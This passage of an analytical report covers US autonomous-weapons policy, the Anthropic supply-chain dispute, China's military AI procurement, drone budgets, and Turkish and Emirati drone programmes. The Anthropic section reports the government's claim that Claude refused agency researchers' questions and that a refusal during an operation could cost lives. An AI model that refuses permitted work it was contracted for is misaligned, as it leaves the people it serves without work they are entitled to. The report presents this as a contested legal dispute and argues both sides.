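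The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must end the attack or get instructions from an operator.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. The Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the plan before formal development begins. The heads of policy and acquisition and the vice chairman then review the finished weapon before troops receive it. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

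The senior reviews don't apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, or to human-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior reviews, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

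Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous. Its partner in the review, Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, warned that the directive could make autonomous weapons easier to develop. According to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that a new working group would help with the senior reviews.

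The critics are right that "appropriate" is vague. An officer who approves every strike and one who only chooses the area where a drone will find and attack targets could both claim to exercise an appropriate level of judgment. But the reviews at least require named officials to take responsibility for a weapon before troops use it.

### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The memo (Department of War, 2026) treats military AI as a race and tells staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Staff are to install new commercial models within 30 days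 of their public release, which leaves little time to test each one in realistic conditions.

Directive 3000.09 is a policy, not a statute, so the board might be able to waive parts of it. However, the strategy doesn't mention the directive, and under the directive only the deputy secretary can waive its senior reviews. The law of war would still apply either way.

The strategy also gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this wording can't forbid a military use that is legal. American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons, so the wording covers them.

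In April the military approved a new targeting doctrine, its official guide to choosing what to attack, but did not publish it. Bloomberg saw the text and described it in a report that NDTV carried. A person currently starts each action, but the doctrine describes possible future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". It also includes a warning against relying too much on AI and leaves commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It doesn't authorise any particular weapon.

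On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The new version must support the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum doesn't specify whether the Pentagon should keep the human judgment standard or the senior reviews. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thinks it could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

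The memorandum also repealed its 2024 predecessor, signed by President Biden, and the guidance attached to it. Breaking Defense reported that this guidance mostly left autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09 and focused on AI that analyses information and supports decisions, including decisions to use lethal force. The guidance also forbade agencies to remove people from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

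The new directive was due on 3 September 2026, but by early December no public report of an updated version had appeared. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The January 2023 version is therefore the latest that people outside the government can read, and they cannot be sure it is still in force.

Congress could put the reviews into law so that the Pentagon couldn't waive them on its own. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for 2027 that would do this (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it chose its targets, and the Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses. The draft would also ban the use of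 AI to decide on a nuclear launch. But the same committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the testing office that would check the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reported that Senate Democrats had blocked the draft in July in protest over the war with Iran. The House had passed its own version, which Liang describes as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon. Negotiators were still working on a final text in November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

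### How the Pentagon follows its own policy

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a rare look at how the Pentagon applies six principles for responsible AI that it adopted in a 2021 memo. The principles include verification and continuous monitoring. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed an official from each of 10 projects that use AI to identify targets, process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. Four of the officials said their project's requirements didn't match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

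Six officials also said that their teams had identified risks in using their systems in the field. If anything, this is a good sign, because teams are supposed to look for risks. The sample of 10 projects is small compared with the Pentagon's total of more than 300 AI projects, and some of the 10 were at an early stage.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon office responsible for the principles had filled 3 of its 10 posts by February 2026. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest. The council that coordinates the work didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. By April 2026 the Pentagon hadn't finished 29 of the 64 tasks it had set itself.

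Practice can also be more cautious than policy. When Bloomberg asked about the targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, although Directive 3000.09 would allow it to. This could be true only of newer AI systems, because some older air defences can select and engage targets on their own.

### What other governments have published

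Most other military powers have published much less. The table compares the United States with China, Russia, Israel, Britain and France, which is subject to the EU AI Act.

| Country | Party to Additional Protocol I | Main public text | Position on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023 | Allowed, with senior review for some types |
| China | Yes | Papers for the UN talks, especially one from 2022 | Ban only an "unacceptable" kind that people can't control or stop |
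| Russia | Yes | Summary of a 2022 defence ministry concept | Each state should choose its own form of human control |
| Israel | No | Statements at the UN talks and by the army | People should exercise appropriate judgment; no detailed public directive |
| Britain | Yes | Policy statement of 2022 and directive of 2024 | Human involvement must suit the context |
| France | Yes | Opinion of the defence ministry's ethics committee, 2021 | Reject fully autonomous lethal weapons, accept partly autonomous ones under conditions |

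China's 2022 paper describes an "unacceptable" weapon as one that is lethal, acts without any human control throughout its mission, can't be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. This position is less strict than it sounds, because few armies would want such a weapon and adding an off switch would be enough to avoid much of the description. France has gone further. Its ethics committee accepts a partly autonomous weapon only if commanders set limits on each mission and remain responsible for it, but the committee's opinion is advice, and a future minister could depart from it.

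The table also shows that a country's legal commitments are a poor guide to how much it reveals. China and Russia are bound by Article 36 but publish little about how they apply it, while the United States isn't bound by it but has described its review process in detail. Britain and France are bound and have also published more specific policies.

An army that publishes no rules may still have them. China's armed forces may have strict secret orders about who can authorise an attack, since the Communist Party has strong reasons to keep control of its weapons. Even when no ban covers a weapon, the law of war limits its use. But secrecy matters to the argument about permissive jurisdictions, because outsiders can't tell a cautious army from a reckless one if neither publishes its rules. A rival planning for the worst may assume that an army with no published rules has no limits.

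Published rules can be misleading. Intelligence officers who used Israel's Lavender system told journalists that they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army denied this and said that its analysts had to check each target independently. If the officers were right, the rule that a human must approve each strike made little difference.

### Limits that suppliers set

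Companies that sell AI to armed forces can add their own restrictions, either by writing them into a contract or by training a model to refuse certain requests. A contract term matters only if the customer respects it or a court enforces it, whereas a trained refusal takes effect during use.

Some companies have relaxed their restrictions on military use. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban in January 2024, and Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. Publishing a model's weights makes such limits almost impossible to enforce. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with links to the Chinese army had built a military question-answering tool on Meta's Llama, whose licence then prohibited military use.

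Anthropic kept its limits, in an important test of whether a supplier can do so. The company had supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, under terms that prohibited their use in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 it refused to remove those terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force.

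On 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain as a security risk, relying on two laws. Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was punishing it for its views in violation of the First and Fifth Amendments to the US constitution.

The courts have reached opposite results under the two laws. In August a federal judge in California found the ban unlawful under the first law, reading it to require a hostile motive that Anthropic didn't have. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the ban under the second law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only that Hegseth's judgment be reasonable, whatever Anthropic's motives. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency,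 and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The government argued that a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths.

The judges in the majority accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but ruled that only its conduct mattered, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the law required a malicious motive. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it on defence work, but it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government.

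Both sides have a serious argument. An army can't safely depend on a tool that its maker might disable or alter in wartime, and voters can't remove a company's executives if they dislike its policy. But the government could have bought from another company without declaring Anthropic a security risk. If officials can respond to a refusal this way, other suppliers have a strong reason not to object to uses they consider dangerous.

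The June memorandum extends the pressure to other companies. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces rely on. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the government's AI policy. Officials can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. It warned that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive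 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. A victory for Anthropic would remove the ban but wouldn't restore its terms, since the Pentagon could still refuse to buy from any company that won't accept "any lawful use".

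## How state ambition turns AI into military systems

The Pentagon could put pressure on Anthropic because it was a customer with other suppliers to choose from. Every military AI system needs a customer. Data and light regulation can make a system cheaper or quicker to build, but they don't give anyone a reason to build it. Unlike a chatbot, software that picks out howitzers in thermal video has almost no buyers except armed forces. Some start-ups develop weapons with investors' money before they have a contract, but the investors fund them because they expect a government to buy the weapons.

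### Between the announcement and the field

Suppose a defence minister promises the army 10,000 drones that can recognise tanks. Parliament has to approve the money. A procurement office then writes down what the drones must do and chooses a supplier, and testers check whether the drones meet those requirements. The army has to decide which soldiers will fly the drones, train them, find radio frequencies, and arrange batteries and repairs. Finally, officers have to plan attacks differently, or the drones will go unused. Different people control each step, and any of them can delay the project.

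The Pentagon's Replicator programme stalled over money and ownership, problems that more data would not have solved. Officials announced it in 2023 to field vast numbers of cheap, expendable drones against China. By 2025 it was struggling because of criticism in Congress over slow progress and the lack of a permanent home or steady funding, according to Defense One (2026). In late 2025 the Pentagon folded it into a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

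Office software can reach military users more quickly than drones can. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military*, published by GovAI, draws on its author's service as an Army aviation officer and on interviews with American and Ukrainian practitioners. AI is already spreading through intelligence analysis and decision support, but the paper predicts more trouble with physical autonomous systems. An intelligence office can install a new model over a network, whereas someone has to manufacture, store, repair and fly a drone.

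### Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity

The idea of adoption capacity comes from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a state can adopt a new way of fighting only if it can afford the technology and its armed forces can change how they recruit, train and operate.

Adopting a military technology takes less money when civilian industry already makes the parts. Organisational change is harder for a force that defines itself by one narrow task, spends little on experiments, or is old enough that many people have built careers on its existing methods. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both money and organisational change, so few navies mastered them. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, but older armed groups with settled methods mostly did not adopt it, while newer groups did.

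The table applies the theory to drones and AI. The ratings are rough judgments, and Horowitz didn't make them.

| What a state wants to field | Money | Organisational change | Who can probably do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few hundred small drones for scouting and dropping grenades | Low | Low | Almost any state, and many armed groups |
| Large armed drones bought abroad | High | Moderate | Wealthy states that already run an air force |
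| Cheap attack drones by the hundred thousand | Moderate | High | States at war, and states with a drone industry that will create new units |
| AI throughout the armed forces | High | Very high | The United States and China, slowly, and small rich forces in part |

Most governments can afford cheap drones. In December 2025 the US Army announced a $1 billion plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, or roughly $2,900 each. But if 1,000 teams each used ten a day in a war, they would use up all 340,000 in 34 days. An army that wants to fight this way needs thousands of trained operators, factories that can replace the losses, and engineers who change the software whenever the enemy changes its jamming. Ukraine built all of this because it was fighting for survival, whereas a peacetime army has to do it despite resistance from people who fly helicopters or command tanks.

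Using AI throughout the armed forces is expensive. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for two systems that connect sensors, commanders and weapons, including the current version of Maven, and another $2.2 billion for AI research, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. Many countries spend less than that on their entire armed forces. The organisational changes are even harder, because units have to share data they have always kept to themselves, and staff officers have to learn when to distrust an AI recommendation.

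In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine. He thought private companies might spread its military uses quickly, leaving pioneers with little advantage, but he left open the possibility that military uses would be hard to derive from commercial AI, which would favour the great powers. In a 2020 talk summarised by NSI (2020), he said the main difficulties in adopting military innovations were more often organisational than financial or technological.

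*Engines of Power* also treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, but concludes that such technologies change armed forces late, across many kinds of equipment at once, and largely by making the wider economy more productive. Armed forces connected to a strong AI industry would therefore benefit most. Horowitz's theory implies that a rich state with young, small forces, such as the UAE, should adopt AI quickly. *Engines of Power*, however, implies that such a state will struggle to get the full benefit if other countries make its chips and weapons.

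### China's civilian suppliers

Official Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into mechanisation, "informatization" (connecting forces through networks) and "intelligentization" (using AI and other new technologies in future wars). Xi Jinping has urged the armed forces to speed up intelligentization.

The main policy for reaching the goal is military-civil fusion, which is meant to let the army draw on civilian companies and universities. Its origins go back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi made it central to his defence plans and opened more military contracts to civilian bidders. Officials have used the term less in public in recent years, but their aims seem unchanged.

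McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, studied who wins the Chinese army's AI-related contracts, using 2,857 contract notices it published in 2023 and 2024. They define AI broadly, including autonomous vehicles, simulators and logistics software. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, and called a company a "nontraditional vendor" if it reported no state ownership.

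| Type of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Published value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The number of contracts for state-owned companies is an estimate from their average contract value and the share of notices without a price.)

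Nontraditional vendors won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the money. The top state-owned winner, the electronics group CETC, won 90 contracts, while only one nontraditional vendor won 20 or more. The average contract, at $170,000, pays for a piece of software or a prototype, and state companies still dominate major weapons procurement.

One exception is Sichuan Tengden, a private company founded in 2016, which sold the Rocket Force a medium-sized armed drone, the TB-001, that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues describe this as one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the military with a complete weapon system. Yet Tengden has closer ties to the state than its private status suggests. Its founder had been a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and provincial governments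 invested heavily in the company.

The study contains one good example of how civilian data can contribute to military AI. The nontraditional vendor with 20 contracts was iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to iFlytek, a speech recognition company that helped build China's voice surveillance system. The army hired iFlytek Digital to develop one system for processing and translating speech and another to support decisions. Experience with recordings of Chinese citizens could plausibly help with the speech system. But these 20 contracts are less than 1% of the total, and many of the other contracts the study describes are for drones, simulators and sensor processing, which don't depend on such recordings.

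China's military-civil fusion policy may still be working. From May to December 2024, the Chinese army published 1,249 AI-related awards, a fifth more than in the same months of 2023. Nontraditional vendors, two-thirds of them founded after 2010, won 61 percent of their bids, compared with 63 percent for state companies. That comparison is unreliable because each notice lists only the three strongest bids. It is also unclear whether the policy caused the growth in private suppliers or whether China's technology industry simply grew.

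The notices leave out classified contracts, which may well include the most important AI projects, so their published total of $535.5 million over two years is a poor guide to what China spends. The notices also record orders, so they don't show whether any unit uses what the army bought.

The army's requests to suppliers give a better idea of its ambitions. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of them from the same two years and finds requests for AI in every domain, for uses such as decision support, sharper sensors and software that combines data from several sources. Many set short deadlines for fairly cheap tests, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, and the government offers civilian firms subsidies and tax breaks to adapt their products. Horowitz's theory treats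 this kind of experimenting as a sign of adoption capacity. But Chinese specialists have described problems with data and testing, and the army has no recent war to show it which experiments worked.

### The American drone budget

The United States publishes more of its plans, so the gap between goal and result is easier to measure. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for what it calls drone dominance. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) gives the breakdown:

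| Purpose | Request |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against enemy drones | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Software that lets unmanned systems work together | $4.5 billion |
| Institutions and personnel | $4.3 billion |

The Pentagon's budget request would raise funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225.9 million in 2026 to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

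Most of the money depended on budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some spending bills by a simple majority, so that one party can act alone. The House Appropriations Committee's regular defence bill, summarised in its *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026), gave the group $1 billion in June. That is exactly the difference between the group's $54.6 billion and the $53.6 billion for drone dominance, so the committee probably met the ordinary part of the request in full. The rest waited for the reconciliation bill.

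The special bill has not passed. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reported in October that the administration wanted $350 billion for defence through reconciliation, but the House's budget plan allowed $60 billion, mostly for munitions and current wars, and the Senate had not acted. Hegseth was still counting on about $50 billion from reconciliation for autonomous systems. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and they will take control on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, conceded that reconciliation was no longer the way to get the money and spoke of "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

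The Pentagon could instead move money from other weapons. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, raised this option in June when he asked how many "exquisite" weapons the department was willing to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Doing so would test Horowitz's theory, since each expensive programme has the backing of a military service, a contractor and members of Congress.

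Deliveries so far are much smaller than the plans. In 2026 the Pentagon sent Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, over 100 unmanned boats and underwater vessels, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) puts the effort at $782 million, about 1.5 percent of the drone dominance request. Russia could make 1,300 Shahed-type drones in little more than three days, based on a figure from the Ukrainian commander-in-chief. Central Command is only one recipient, and the Army expected to receive tens of thousands of small drones in 2026. Still, Hegseth had spoken in October of "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack systems that year.

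### A new office and a proposed command

Hegseth has also tried to change who makes the decisions. A memo of 29 June created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems, who reports to the deputy defense secretary and oversees small and medium drones, unmanned boats, ground robots, counter-drone systems, and the AI and swarming software that guide them. According to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026), the manager's office decides whether a weapon moves to the next stage of development, can order the services to shift money between programmes, and can stop any system from reaching troops. Large programmes such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet, stay with the services.

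These powers address several problems that can stall a project. They give drones the permanent institutional home that Replicator lacked and let one person overrule a military service that would rather buy something else, but they can't replace funding that Congress hasn't approved.

The office also works with less outside testing. In 2025 Hegseth cut the civilian staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 to 30, and government auditors found that it now watches 15 of about 110 active programmes on one fast-track route. At an Army conference in October he asked officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away", in keeping with the January strategy's preference for speed. Less testing gets systems to troops sooner, but it raises the risk that troops will be the first to find a fault.

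On 30 September Hegseth proposed a further step, an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The American military services recruit, train and buy equipment, while combatant commands direct operations. The new command would have some of both roles, as Special Operations Command does. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already put a similar command in its draft defence act in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

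By early December the command existed only as a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that set the deadlines. The services were to receive instructions on career fields for robotics by 4 December, officials were to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December, and the president was to receive a nominee for commander by 7 January. The command is supposed to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

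Creating a new combatant command requires a law. Under the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress doesn't pass one. Support for the command in this year's defence act looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The Democrats will take over the committees four days before the nomination deadline.

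The career fields may matter more than the headquarters. An army keeps skilled drone operators only if they can be promoted without giving up drone work. The US Army has started to offer this through a robotics speciality for warrant officers, its technical experts. This is the organisational change Horowitz has in mind, and it costs little compared with the drones.

### Turkey's drones and their foreign parts

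Turkey became a drone power without a large stock of data. American lawmakers resisted selling it armed drones, so the government turned to domestic firms. Baykar, a family company, developed the Bayraktar TB2, a propeller-driven drone that carries small guided bombs made by the Turkish firm Roketsan. Turkish forces bought it and flew it against Kurdish militants, which gave Baykar's engineers a steady customer and years of reports from use in the field. Turkey later used the TB2 in Syria and Libya, and Azerbaijan used it against Armenian forces in 2020. More than 30 countries have ordered it.

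The TB2 owes more to ambition and reliable orders than to advanced AI, since a ground crew flies the mission and chooses the targets. A smaller Turkish weapon, the Kargu quadcopter made by STM, comes closer to autonomy. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces there had used it against retreating troops, and that its makers had programmed it to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that the Kargu had killed anyone in that mode, and STM says a person approves each strike.

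Foreign parts have been Turkey's weak point. Canada suspended exports of the TB2's camera in 2020 and cancelled the permits the next year, after finding that Azerbaijan had used the drones in its war. The Austrian maker of the TB2's engine also restricted sales. Turkey replaced the camera with one from the defence electronics company Aselsan and developed a domestic engine. Replacing foreign engines is harder for larger aircraft. Baykar's heavier Akıncı drone entered service with Ukrainian engines, and the prototypes of Turkey's new fighter, the Kaan, fly with American ones.

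### What the Emirates can buy

The UAE is richer per person than Turkey but has far fewer people, only about a million of them citizens. In 2019 it merged about 25 companies into a state defence group, EDGE, which makes guided bombs, small attack drones and electronic warfare equipment. EDGE has also bought expertise, taking a majority stake in the Estonian ground-robot maker Milrem in 2023. The government has hired military leadership from abroad too. Mike Hindmarsh, a retired Australian general, commanded its Presidential Guard for years.

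The United Arab Emirates has relied on imports for larger drones. When Washington wouldn't sell it armed drones, it bought the Chinese Wing Loong, which it used in Libya. In December 2021 the Emirates suspended talks on a later American offer of F-35 fighters, Reaper drones and munitions, worth about $23 billion, over American conditions. The next year Reuters reported that Baykar had delivered 20 TB2 drones to the country.

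Having several sellers protects the United Arab Emirates from any one refusal and fits Horowitz's expectation that money can quickly get a small force modern equipment. The country has no such choice with advanced AI chips, because the best ones come from American companies and need American export licences. The Falcon language models show that Emirati engineers can build AI on imported chips, but access to those chips comes with conditions. In 2024 G42, the country's leading AI company, was pulling out of its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment as Microsoft prepared to invest $1.5 billion in the company.

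## Whether permissive jurisdictions speed up weapons development

The UAE has money, a state arms group and several foreign suppliers, and it publishes little about what its armed forces may do with AI. If light rules speed up weapons development, they should do so in a country like this. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Rules slow at least one stage of weapons development.
2. A permissive state removes that delay.
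3. The models, data, engineers and money for the work are available there.
4. An army can field the finished weapon, or its maker can export it.

All four have to be true. A country without rules may also lack engineers, and a company may quickly build a weapon that no army wants.

### How much time a lighter review saves

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security website, argues that the technology for stopping drones already exists, including interceptors that cost $14,500 each and have destroyed more than 1,000 drones in Ukraine. It says an enemy can defeat a jammer by changing a drone's software in a few hours, while the American response takes months to get through procurement. The author, who dealt with roadside bombs for the Army from 2010 to 2013, calls this a "cycle-time gap".

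How much of the gap a permissive state could close depends on how much of the development cycle is spent on reviews. Suppose, for illustration, that a company needs 50 weeks to get a small attack drone with target-recognition software from first idea to the troops.

| Stage | Weeks | Share of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing what the army needs and signing a contract | 10 | 20% |
| Collecting data, training the model and building a prototype | 15 | 30% |
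| Testing | 10 | 20% |
| Legal and safety reviews | 10 | 20% |
| Making the drones and training the troops | 5 | 10% |

If reviews take a share s of the cycle and a permissive state removes a fraction r of the review time, the cycle gets shorter by s × r. In this example, reviews take ten of the 50 weeks, so halving them saves 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent, which is five weeks. Eliminating them saves ten weeks. The contract also takes ten weeks, and lax weapons law does not shorten it. The saving is smaller if the lawyers can work while the factory is making the drones, because earlier approval then doesn't bring delivery forward.

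Review probably takes up a small share of the time needed to develop big weapons. GAO found that the Pentagon's major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. A six-month review would be about 4 percent of that, so halving it would save about 2 percent. The Pentagon also has a faster route that should take no more than five years, but some programmes on it fell behind because they started with technology that wasn't ready.

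For software updates, by contrast, legal review can take up most of the development time. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario from a symposium on the law of war in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the other side's targeting software stops recognising them. The engineers may have to send out a new version within hours. If they take one day and the legal review takes ten, the review makes up 91 percent of the cycle, and an army that skips it gets the update on day 1 instead of day 11. If the enemy changed its disguise every week, the slower army's updates would always arrive after the next change.

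The first premise is most convincing here, but only if every update needs a new review. Michael Meier of Georgetown University argues in the Lieber Institute's *Unleashing Drone Dominance* (2025) that only a significant change should require one. He also wants lawyers in combat units to do the reviews instead of senior lawyers in the Pentagon. Both changes would remove much of the delay without altering the legal standard weapons must meet.

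### What American approvals have delayed

The best public figures on American approvals are deadlines, so they give the delay officials will tolerate, not the time approvals used to take. Some come from *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (Department of Defense, 2025), a memo that Hegseth signed in July 2025. Others come from the September 2026 memo on counter-drone weapons described in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

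| Approval | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Adding a foreign or unfamiliar drone to the Pentagon's approved list | 14 days |
| Arming a small drone | 30 days |
| Certifying a battery | 7 days |
| Legal review of a counter-drone weapon | 10 days |
| Letting a tested counter-drone system run on military networks | Days or weeks, down from months |

A small drone that needed the first three approvals one after another would wait up to 51 days, about 15 percent of a 50-week cycle. Most of the entries concern hazards such as battery fires and hacking, and have little to do with the law of war. An army in a permissive state faces the same hazards, so it has to make some of the same checks or accept the accidents.

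The United States has also been removing delays at home. Under the July 2025 memo, colonels can buy and test small drones on their own authority, and software updates are supposed to reach drones within hours of an automated security check. The September memo bars the military services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to ExecutiveGov.

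Army evaluators have also simplified their safety approvals. According to Sumpter (2025), in *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*, each approval used to cover one unit in one place until a fixed date. Evaluators can now leave out the expiry date if the equipment stays the same, and a single group approval covers unarmed commercial drones on the approved list.

Directive 3000.09 is the American rule aimed most directly at autonomous weapons, and no public evidence shows that it has ever stopped one. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through the directive's senior review. Breaking Defense suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or officials had waived it. In 2023 the Pentagon repeatedly declined to say whether it had approved any such weapon, according to DefenseScoop's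 *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that senior officials still haven't publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must give Congress a yearly report on approvals and deployments until 2029, and publishing those reports could settle the matter.

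A rule can also delay weapons by discouraging people from proposing them. Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders see the directive as a de facto barrier. Michael Horowitz, who developed the theory of adoption capacity and ran the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, blames myths about it for delays (*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). Many officials believe that it bans autonomous weapons or requires a human "in the loop", a phrase that doesn't appear in it. It also doesn't regulate research, prototypes or early experiments, because the first senior review comes after them.

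Horowitz calls the review a simple checklist of existing requirements, while CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the process "incredibly rigorous". Horowitz helped to write the policy and has a reason to play down its burden, so his admission that misunderstandings of it have slowed projects carries some weight. Nobody has measured these delays. A country with no directive would have avoided the confusion, but the Pentagon would also have avoided it by explaining its directive better.

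A permissive state can remove only its own rules, so a company that develops a targeting system in the Gulf still has to satisfy the German army's lawyers and testers to sell it to Germany. Formal law is also a poor guide to which states are permissive. Ukraine and the UAE must review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, while the United States has no treaty duty to do so. How permissive a state is depends on how strictly its government applies its rules, which outsiders can seldom see.

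### Why companies test weapons in Ukraine

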